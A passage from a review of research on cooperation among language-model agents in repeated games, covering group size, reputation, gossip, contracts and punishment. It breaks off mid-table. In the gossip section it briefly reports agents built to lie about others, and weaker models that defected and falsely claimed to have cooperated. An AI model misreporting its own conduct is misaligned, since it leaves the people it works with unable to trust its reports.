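A simplified calculation for the public goods game shows how the two work together. Suppose half the players contribute in the first round and continue only while everyone else does, and the other half never contribute. Over 20 rounds, these are their average earnings:

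| | Conditional cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| Groups of 64 | 20.0 | 21.0 |

In groups of four, an eighth of conditional cooperators are placed with three others like themselves and earn 40 each. This more than makes up for what the other conditional cooperators lose in the first round, after which their groups stop contributing. Groups of 64 almost never cooperate fully, so conditional cooperators are left with only the first-round loss. They could keep contributing despite a few defectors, but those defectors would then profit for the whole game.

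Small groups have a further advantage in the commons because each player's own harvest noticeably affects the stock. When the stock is full, a light harvest yields 2 units and a heavy one 4. If everybody harvests lightly, the stock grows back completely and each player earns 40 units in 20 rounds, but if everybody harvests heavily, nothing is left after one round.

If one player in a group of four always harvests heavily while the rest harvest lightly, it earns about 46 units, only slightly more than the 40 it would earn by harvesting lightly, and its partners' earnings fall to 23. If one partner responds by harvesting heavily from the second round on, the first player ends up with about 15. In a group of 64, a lone heavy harvester earns about 79, and the others lose less than 1 unit each. If one of them starts harvesting heavily too, the first player still earns about 78. A selfish player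 therefore has good reason to harvest lightly in a small group but almost none in a large one.

### Gemini's strategies in the commons

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies fit this pattern. In groups of four, the commons did well even when all users had asked Gemini for selfish strategies. In the simulations with 16 games per generation, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, half of them with the selfish instruction. With *β* at 4, selfish Gemini strategies made up 87% of the population and only 12% of users still had a collective instruction, but welfare efficiency rose to 94%.

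The strategies' behaviour outside the evolutionary simulation helps explain why. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all possible histories of its opponents' behaviour in a four-player, seven-round game and recorded how often it cooperated. This gave a profile of cooperation for each model and attitude, selfish or collective. Gemini had the most cooperative selfish strategies and the least cooperative collective ones, so its two sets were less distinct than those of the other models.

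Gemini's selfish strategies were also much more likely to cooperate in the first round. This matters because a commons that everyone harvests heavily at the start never recovers. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the last round.

This restraint did not preserve the shared stock in large groups. In groups of 64, Gemini's share of users in the commons was only 17%, and selfish strategies from Claude and GPT together made up two thirds of the population. Under the published growth rule, the stock shrinks towards zero if more than a third of the players always harvest heavily, so a few cautious players can't sustain it.

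High welfare in the small commons therefore did not require users to choose the collective instruction. Users copy a model and an instruction together, and a successful pair can spread for reasons that are not apparent from its instruction. Accuracy and token use were similarly linked in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, with a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents.

In the simulations with 16 games per generation, 60% of users in groups of four ended with a selfish instruction in the public goods game, and 81% did in the collective-risk game. Small groups still kept much of their welfare because some selfish strategies cooperated when doing so raised their own payoff.

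### One group or many

Competition between groups also requires several groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping groups at six players and varying the population size. In the game, each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, all players lose their remaining units with a known probability. Splitting the target equally requires 2 units per player per round.

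The researchers first measured what five current models earned when they played in mixed groups, then used those payoffs in a simulation with the Fermi rule. Two models matter most here. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in almost every round, and Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing.

One such omission can ruin a group. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool at 118. If the probability of disaster is 90%, the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. The sixth would have kept 20 by contributing 20, so it has lost most of its own money as well as everybody else's, but it still looks successful compared with its neighbours.

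When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups weighted by the models' success reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely. In a population of 30, which formed random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. In this larger population, users could compare members of failed groups with members of groups that had kept their money. The switch from Qwen to Gemini already occurred with seven or eight agents, when the groups overlap but don't all have the same members.

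At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations. The other winners also won under stronger selection, but not under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the competing models, so the ranking is fragile. The study better supports the general point that a larger population can favour cooperation while group size stays the same.

Huynh and colleagues also summarize a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues that deliberately selected between groups. According to their summary, prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but remained prosocial when it acted on groups.

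### What the result for large groups depends on

Cooperators in the simulation have few ways to defend themselves. Players in the study of hundreds of agents are anonymous, and they learn how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones. A cooperator can punish a defector only by ceasing to contribute, which hurts the other cooperators equally. Players cannot talk, so they cannot agree on anything in advance. Nor can they reduce a contribution slightly as a warning, because they have only two actions. They also know when the game ends.

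The starting conditions favour selfishness too, since half of the users begin with an instruction to be selfish. The wording of the instructions also matters. The researchers used four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" for collective and "opportunistic" for selfish. In the commons, all three models wrote strategies for the word "collective" that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for the other three collective words.

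In the public goods game, members of a larger group also have less reason to contribute, because the fund doubles no matter how many people share it. A contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar in a group of four and about 3 cents in a group of 64. The experiment therefore does not show how group size would affect cooperation if the private return stayed the same. Its design may still be a fair model of many real situations, in which one person's restraint matters less as the number of users grows.

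An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, provides a partial check. It used six models and a different rule, under which most users copied others in proportion to their payoffs. Welfare efficiency was again lower in large groups, at 12%, 20% and 5% in the three games, compared with 20%, 52% and 73% in groups of four. But efficiency in the public goods game was low even in groups of four, so small groups don't always cooperate. The most successful agents in that game also differed between versions. In the earlier version, Claude Haiku 4.5 with an "exploitative" instruction took the largest share in all 100 runs at both group sizes, while in the later one, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini was the most common choice in large groups.

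Both versions assume that users can see what others earn and will switch freely. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that brand loyalty and switching costs could slow the process, and they treat the results as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results appear to conflict with the cooperative outcomes in two-player games, and leaves open whether the selection method or the population size explains the difference. Both are unlikely to be the main cause, because the later study used the same 512 users and the same copying rule for both group sizes, and efficiency in the public goods game still fell from 65% to 4%. Huynh's results even suggest that a larger population can help.

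The more important difference is whether a player can respond to the partner that exploited it. In a two-player match of 1,000 rounds, withdrawing cooperation hurts only the exploiter, and the match is long enough for the exploiter's losses to exceed its initial gain. GPT-5.4 Mini defected almost constantly and failed under those conditions. In the public goods and collective-risk games, which had 64 anonymous players, the same tendency made its selfish strategies the most successful because the other players could not single them out.

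## Do agents return favours, and does a reputation system help?

Players who know whom they face, or can see how a stranger has behaved, can refuse to cooperate with defectors while cooperating with everyone else, which anonymous players in large groups cannot do. CoopEval, a comparison of cooperation mechanisms by Tewolde and colleagues, tests whether language models make this distinction. A mechanism here is an addition to a game that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player without removing any of the original moves or adding points to the total.

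The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, and counted Gemini as two models because it played both with and without reasoning. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points, and the moves had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. Every possible combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs given at the start, and there were three other games:

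- In the public goods game, three players share a fund that grows by half, so a contributed unit returns half a unit to its giver.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Two players who both name 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by naming 4, and the same temptation leads all the way down to 2.
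- In this version of the trust game, an investor decides whether to add $4 to the $1 that a trustee already holds. The money quadruples, and the trustee either splits it equally or keeps it all. Both decide at the same time.

### Four mechanisms in one prisoner's dilemma

When the game is repeated, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and each sees what happened in the last three rounds. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates can expect to earn 10 points, and one who always defects can expect 7.

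With a reputation system, players change partners every round but see the new partner's last three rounds. A player who defects gains 1 point immediately. If the next three partners respond by defecting, the player can earn at most 1 point from each instead of 2. The loss, weighted by the chance that those rounds take place, is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, which is more than the player gained. A fuller version of the record also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Players can then follow a norm called standing, under which a player loses good standing only by defecting against someone who has it.

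Under mediation, a player can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator announces its rule in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Under this rule, if the other player delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own. If the other player does not delegate, the mediator defects, which is the best reply anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone.

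A contract attaches payments to moves. Suppose that each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. The game then looks like this:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First player defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 point would have this effect.

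The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and they all voted on which proposal to use. Agents could still refuse to delegate to the mediator, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation under all four mechanisms, though for reputation the full proof needs the longer record. They also point out that universal defection remains a stable outcome under each mechanism. The mechanisms differ in how much a player must assume about others. Once a suitable contract is in force, a player only has to compare two payoffs, whereas under reputation it must expect strangers to read its record and reward it for cooperating.

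### What the mechanisms achieved

The table converts the average payoffs into welfare efficiency, which is 0% in these games if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
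| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. This lowered its score in the prisoner's dilemma to an average of 0.72 points, less than the 1 point each player earns when both defect.

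Contracts and mediation worked best, partly because a group needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when an available mediator would have helped them.

However, contracts can raise the total and still leave a player worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts (standard error 0.62), less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78 (standard error 0.29), more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays. Both averages are uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude is sometimes too generous under contracts while the population still includes occasional defectors such as Qwen. Mediation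 also requires a mediator the players trust, and contracts require a way to enforce payments, either of which strangers may lack.

### Why selection now favours cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned more. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps the more successful ones gained share. Without a mechanism, average efficiency fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition it rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediation or contracts it reached almost 100%.

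Selection had destroyed cooperation in large anonymous groups because defectors scored more than the cooperators around them. With these mechanisms, cooperators score more than defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points and Claude 2.08. As users stop using GPT-4o, the remaining agents meet more partners who delegate to the mediator, so the average score rises.

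Group size also contributes to the contrast, since these games had two or three players, whereas groups of four had kept much of their cooperation under selection even when the players were anonymous. The simulation only redistributed users among six existing models, so nobody could introduce an agent designed to exploit the winners. It also did not cover reputation, where an agent's payoff comes from a changing set of partners rather than fixed pairings of models.

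### Do agents reward a good record?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation adds one point to the total, so efficiency equals the share of cooperative moves. Agents cooperated in 77% of moves when they kept the same partner and 41% when partners changed every round, even though they could see each new partner's record.

The agents' written reasoning also differed, according to GPT-5.2's labels. Agents with a fixed partner sometimes cited reciprocity, and those that did were mostly Claude and Gemini with reasoning. Agents with changing partners never cited it, and 58% of their texts mentioned uncertainty about what others intended.

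Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. This apparent reversal of indirect reciprocity comes from a flawed comparison. Players lack a history only in the first round, so the comparison is also between the first round and later ones. By then, agents may have met defectors and become more cautious with everyone. A partner who cooperated in the previous round may also have defected in the one before.

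Agents punished bad records, defecting against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time. For cooperation to be worthwhile, they would also have had to cooperate with recent cooperators much more often than with defectors. A player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when a partner cooperates. Partners must therefore cooperate with a recent cooperator at least 63 percentage points more often than with a recent defector if they look only at the last move, or about 26 percentage points more often if they respond equally to all three visible rounds.

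One possible explanation is that agents use a record only to predict what the partner will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate still scores more by defecting. It has a selfish reason to cooperate only if it considers how future partners will read its own record. The stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, fits this explanation. In that game the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, and agents with access to records scored 4.96 out of a possible 5 points, more than under repetition, mediation or contracts. A score that high means they cooperated from the first round, before any records existed, so knowing that others would see their moves may have been enough.

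Many agents also got bad records at the start. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Agents that then defect to punish defectors get bad records themselves. The longer record could have shown that such a defection was justified, but efficiency was lower with it in all four games.

When Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of a further round from 70% to 80% and then 90%, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record fell from 54% to 41% and then 32%, even though more expected rounds should make a good record more valuable. Their scoring may explain some of the fall. It weights each round by the chance that play gets that far, so the first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance is 70%, but little more than 10% when it is 90%. If cooperation declines over time,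 raising the chance will lower the score even if agents behave in exactly the same way. With the longer record, the results showed no steady trend.

### When recipients spread the word

Records can work much better than this. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donor game in which no pair meets twice. A donor gives either a fixed amount or nothing, and only the donor and the recipient see the choice. The recipient then sends everyone a message about the donor in its own words, choosing one of five tones from praise to criticism. Later donors can read all earlier messages. The researchers told every agent to pursue its own long-term payoff.

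Players swap roles after every round, so a donor that refuses saves the cost *c* now but may lose the benefit *b* in the next round. If a payoff one round later counts for *γ* times as much as a payoff now, giving is worthwhile when

*γb* ≥ *c*,

provided that recipients report truthfully and donors refuse to help reported defectors. Zhu and colleagues set *γ* to 0.99. They compared these agents with others that made decisions in the same way but could not send messages. The table shows how often donors gave when the game had no known end.

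| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Average cooperation rose from about 6% to 86%. Each figure comes from five runs, and the three lowest figures with gossip are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. The runs were also short. The reported image scores stay between -4 and 4, which implies that each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

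These messages are cheap talk, and if donors ignored them, universal defection would again be stable. But a recipient has little to gain from lying about a donor it will never meet again, whereas the antisocial fisher Luke profited directly from false promises. Zhu and colleagues also tested agents with a reason to lie, adding two that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the pair. When donors could report on their own conduct, weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their payoffs.

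Cooperation also dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1. Telling agents that 1 was positive and 0 negative helped, so part of the advantage of words is that agents know what they mean. Several models still cooperated less than they did with full messages.

### Ratings and a choice of partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a reputation system that also lets agents choose whom to deal with. After each meeting, an agent describes its own reputation and the other agent's in words and rates each from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep the other agent as a contact and whether to gossip about it to someone else. A listener judges how credible the gossip is before updating its rating of that agent.

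Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The percentages below are average cooperation levels in the last five rounds, across five runs. Agents in the bottom row still had memories and contacts, but no ratings or gossip.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
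| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The text puts cooperation without ratings below 20%, which contradicts the third row. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system raised cooperation from 10% to 95% for Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The instructions described half of the agents as altruistic and half as self-interested. If each agent had followed its description, cooperation would have been near 50%. Most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating without ratings or gossip, and most of the self-interested agents must have started cooperating under the full system.

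The cause of the change is less clear. The prompt for each rating lists an inclination to help and cooperate among the traits that deserve a good reputation. It therefore reminds agents after every meeting that cooperation is good, which might raise cooperation even if nobody else saw the ratings. Ren and colleagues removed the self-ratings and the ratings of others together, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the risk of losing partners.

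Gossip added only two to four percentage points in RepuNet, although it accounted for nearly all of the effect in Zhu and colleagues' study. This is probably because RepuNet agents can keep their contacts and meet them again, so they have ratings based on their own experience. Much of RepuNet's success may therefore come from direct reciprocity and partner choice. Unlike defecting in return, dropping a defector isolates it without adding a defection to the punisher's own record. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents were not using it mainly to warn one another.

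### How far gossip travels

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) directly varied how far gossip spreads, but the agents learn by trial and error and use no language model. When an agent sees another behave well or badly, it slightly adjusts its opinion of that agent by a fixed rule. It then replaces that opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance. A distance of zero keeps opinions private, and an unlimited distance spreads them to everyone. The network changes constantly, either because the program forms new groups in a prisoner's dilemma or because the agents move around.

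In the game Harvest, agents move around picking apples, which grow back faster where more are left and never grow back in an area picked bare. Agents can also temporarily remove one another from the game. In earlier work on Harvest, learning agents came to preserve the apples mainly by removing competitors. Wu found that how far gossip spread affected cooperation in both games. In Harvest, spreading reputations increased the number of apples picked and made agents more peaceful and less likely to exhaust the supply.

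The reward that each agent learns to maximise also includes the agent's own reputation. Cooperation here therefore shows that information can spread well enough to support such a reward, but not that agents would care about their reputation without it.

### What makes a record useful

The table compares the records in these four studies.

| | Who writes the record | What it contains | Can it be wrong? | What agents learn about its use |
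|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | The program | Moves and points from the last three rounds | No | Future partners will see their moves and may respond |
| Zhu and colleagues | The recipient | A judgement in words | Yes, including by lying | They can praise or criticise others and read all messages |
| Ren and colleagues | Each agent, from experience and gossip | A description and a rating | Yes, including by lying | Which traits deserve a good reputation, and to consider it when choosing contacts |
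| Wu | Each observer, by a fixed rule | An average opinion | Yes, but only through limited observation | Nothing in words, but their own reputation affects their reward |

Accuracy does not explain the differences, because the only record guaranteed to be accurate had the weakest effect among the language-model studies. More information did not reliably help either. Tewolde and colleagues got worse results with the longer record, although a longer trace helped Claude in the donor game.

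The more successful records include a judgement. An agent that reads "A1, received 3pts" has to work out whether the move was selfish, whether the victim deserved it and how to respond. If the message instead criticises a donor for refusing to help, the agent learns that the move was selfish and gets a hint about how to respond. Cooperation fell when Zhu and colleagues switched the messages to unexplained zeros and ones, which supports this explanation because only the form of the messages changed.

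Telling agents what to value probably helps too, but the evidence is weaker. The studies also differ in their games, their models and how much future payoffs count. Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models in one population, including some that defected from the start, while each of Zhu and colleagues' figures is for agents running on a single model. Adding a one-word verdict to each entry in CoopEval's records, and changing nothing else, would show how much the verdict itself contributes. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing records with explicit social norms.

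Even when agents understand each other's records well, they can only refuse to help a defector or avoid it, and cannot take back what it has already gained.

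## Does punishment sustain cooperation among agents?

Costly punishment lets an agent spend its own resources to reduce another's, which can cancel out a defector's gains. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, it kept students contributing until the last round. Groups of language-model agents have responded to it much less consistently.

### Four punishments in 7,200 encounters

Vallinder and Hughes added punishment to their donor game by letting a donor spend *x* units to take 2*x* away from the recipient. They introduced the option in two sentences of the prompt, using the second to warn agents that others might punish them too. They again did five runs with each model.

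| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average score compared with the ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Almost the same |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

Each model had 7,200 encounters (72 per game, two games per generation, ten generations and five runs), so Claude agents punished about four times in total and Gemini agents about 1,000 times. At least one of the five Claude runs must have had no punishment.

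Four acts of punishment are too few to have raised Claude's scores by making free riders poorer, but the threat of punishment might have raised them. An agent warned that it can be punished may give more from the start, and if everyone gives more, nobody has a reason to punish. The rarity of punishment would then be a sign that the threat worked. Vallinder and Hughes did not test this, because they always paired the warning with the option to punish. Showing agents the warning but giving them no way to punish would separate the effect of the warning from that of the option.

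Chance could also explain the difference. Three of five Claude runs improved substantially without punishment, and more did with it. Even if all five runs with punishment had improved, a lead of that size would arise by chance about two times in nine. The rise in scores may also reflect only a small change in behaviour, since raising gifts from 75% to 83% of holdings doubles a population's final wealth.

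Gemini's losses are easier to explain. A donor that spends 1 unit on punishment immediately destroys 3 units, its own and two of the recipient's, and the loss then compounds. If everyone gives half, 1 unit spent on punishment in the first round leaves the population with about 91 fewer units at the end. Gemini agents punished in one encounter out of seven, and any deterrence this achieved did not make up for the losses.

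### A choice between two groups

These agents could not opt out of possible punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents choose whether to join a group that allowed it. The paper adapted a 2006 experiment by the economist Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, in which people could move between a group with sanctions and one without. Most eventually moved to the group with sanctions.

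Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joins one of two groups, only one of which allows sanctions, then decides how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions then see one another's contributions and can spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment subtracts 3.

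An agent in the group with sanctions therefore earns

(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × *C*/*N* + 20 − *s* + *r* − 3*p*,

where *c* is its own contribution, *C* the group's total contribution and *N* the number of members. It gives *s* tokens in sanctions of either kind and receives *r* reward tokens and *p* punishment tokens. In the paper's own example, one of two members contributes 15 tokens, receives 16 from the fund, spends one token on a sanction and receives one reward. It earns 5 + 16 + 19 + 1 = 41.

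A round with all seven agents in the group shows how much punishment it takes to stop a free rider. If six contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the fund grows from 120 tokens to 192 and pays 27.4 to each member, including the free rider.

| | Each contributor | The free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| After each contributor spends 1 token on punishment | 46.4 | 49.4 |
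| If all seven had contributed everything | 52 | 52 |

The free rider still earns more than the others, but less than the 52 tokens it would have earned by contributing. If only five contributors had punished it, it would have ended with 52.4 tokens and gained by free riding. The punishment therefore works only if all six contributors take part, but each can save a token by leaving it to the other five.

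These are the results, with each model's average contribution out of 20 tokens. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% in the final periods | Not reported | 1.66 |
| **Ordinary models** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
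| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four types by how their contributions changed over time. All four ordinary models contributed more and more. The o1-mini agents contributed less and less, left the group with sanctions and ended up contributing nothing. With low or medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. The contributions of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung up and down, but this unstable type rests on only two runs, because cost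 limited each of them to one run, compared with five for each of the other models.

The experiments took place in early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The results still show that being able to join a group that allowed sanctions did not stop reasoning models from free riding.

### Did the sanctions produce the contributions?

Llama agents contributed as much as people did and joined the group with sanctions just as readily. But every reported condition offered that group. Without a baseline condition that lacked it, the results do not show whether sanctions increased the agents' contributions as they had increased people's.

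A sensitivity test suggests that the Llama agents would have contributed almost as much without the threat of punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the damage of a punishment token from 3 to 1, which raised the number of tokens needed to deter a lone free rider in a group of seven from six to 16. Llama's average contribution stayed at 18.8. When they instead tripled the cost of punishing, it was 18.5. They ran each variation only once, but a group that contributed out of fear of punishment should have contributed less after at least the first change.

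The agents also rarely mentioned fear of punishment in their explanations. According to GPT-4o's labels, increasingly cooperative agents appealed to cooperation in 91.5% of their explanations for contributing, and to avoiding punishment or retaliation in 13.5%. Agents may also have joined the group with sanctions because they thought only its members received the second 20 tokens. In an alternative version of the prompt, the rules mention these tokens only for that group, although the reported payoffs make sense only if everyone received them.

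Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that all the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people did the opposite. A low ratio does not have to mean little punishment, however. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, while each punishment token destroys 4 in total. If the payoffs follow the published rules, the average payoff should therefore be

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens per agent).

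Llama agents earned 46.8 tokens per round. With the same contributions and no punishment, they would have earned 51.2. The gap corresponds to about one punishment token per agent in every round. GPT-4o agents hardly punished, and they earned slightly more than Llama agents, 48.1 tokens per round, even though they contributed 5 tokens less on average.

High-effort o3-mini did worst. Its agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. By the same calculation, they each spent over 2.5 tokens per round on punishment. As with Gemini in the donor game, the agents that used punishment most ended up poorer.

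### When contributors receive the punishment

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests whether punishment raises contributions by comparing groups with and without it. The agents are Qwen 2.5 models, an older open-weights family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They play Fehr and Gächter's game with the same return of 0.4 per contributed token, but each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the punished player.

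In the human data that Teo uses, punishment raised the average contribution in the last round from 3 tokens to 15.2. For the agents it lowered contributions at every size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
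| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The last column shows whom the agents punished. At three of the six model sizes, agents punished higher contributors more. If the figures count points, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent that gave one more token would lose, on average, nearly 1.9 more tokens to punishment, in addition to the 0.6 it loses by contributing. Agents at the two sizes with values near zero punished without regard to contributions, and only the largest model punished low contributors more.

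Some people also punish contributors, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the agents' behaviour, because the punishment they received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment they gave in the next. Agents with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already targeted high contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge, though those with 7 billion began by targeting low contributors.

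Teo argues more broadly that agents do not adapt as a game unfolds. This argument draws on level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. According to Teo, a model recognises the type of game, adopts the level it associates with that type and uses that level in every round.

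The main evidence comes from games without punishment. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' average contribution rose slightly at every model size. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model still gave its usual amount in all but one of the tests.

But agents that respond to one another can also contribute steadily. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, its own contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each one-token increase in their average contribution, a response about as strong as people's. Four copies of such a model that start with similar amounts would keep giving similar amounts, each in response to the others. To show that the agents do not adapt, Teo would need to change some players' behaviour halfway through a game and see whether the rest react.

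A more serious problem with the punishment results is that the agents may not have known, when they chose their contributions, that others could punish them. The appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt exactly, but none of the printed contribution prompts mentions punishment, and the game history lists only contributions and earnings. If agents in the punishment condition saw the same text, they could at best have noticed that their earnings were lower than expected. Fehr and Gächter's students knew about punishment from the start. The agents' failure to respond may therefore reflect what they knew rather than how they reason.

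Punishment also could not have raised the models' contributions as much as it raised people's, which went up by 12.2 tokens. The maximum contribution was 20 tokens. Without punishment, the largest model already gave 8 and the others gave more, so no model could have increased its contribution by more than 12.

Teo cautions that the tendency to punish contributors changes with model size and with the wording of the option, so other researchers need to replicate the finding. Teo also notes that the software recorded any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, so agents may have punished more than the data show.

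The prompt's wording also affected contributions. The table shows results for prompts that called the punishment a "deduction". With "fees" instead, the 7-billion-parameter model gave 16.03 tokens in the last round, slightly more than without punishment. With "points", the 14-billion-parameter model gave 5.92, less than half of what it gave without punishment. The size of the decrease is therefore uncertain, but no wording produced an increase close to the one seen in humans.

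### Agents with instructions to punish

An experimenter can tell agents whom to punish if they do not punish the right players on their own. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues gave eight Llama-3-70B agents written strategies from an earlier mathematical model of punishment. The agents met in groups of four at a pub and a café and split the bill equally. An agent cooperated by ordering the cheap meal and defected by ordering the expensive one, which the others helped to pay for.

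There were four strategies:

- Punishers cooperate and punish defectors.
- Moralists do the same, and also punish anyone who fails to punish.
- Easy-going cooperators never punish, which makes them second-order free riders.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, then cooperate for good.

After each of ten meals, agents could switch to the strategy of a more successful agent under the Fermi rule, with *β* set to 1. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting populations and three penalties, and ran each combination once.

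| Starting population | Penalty left to the model | Punished agent loses 3, punisher pays 1 | Punished agent loses 6, punisher pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
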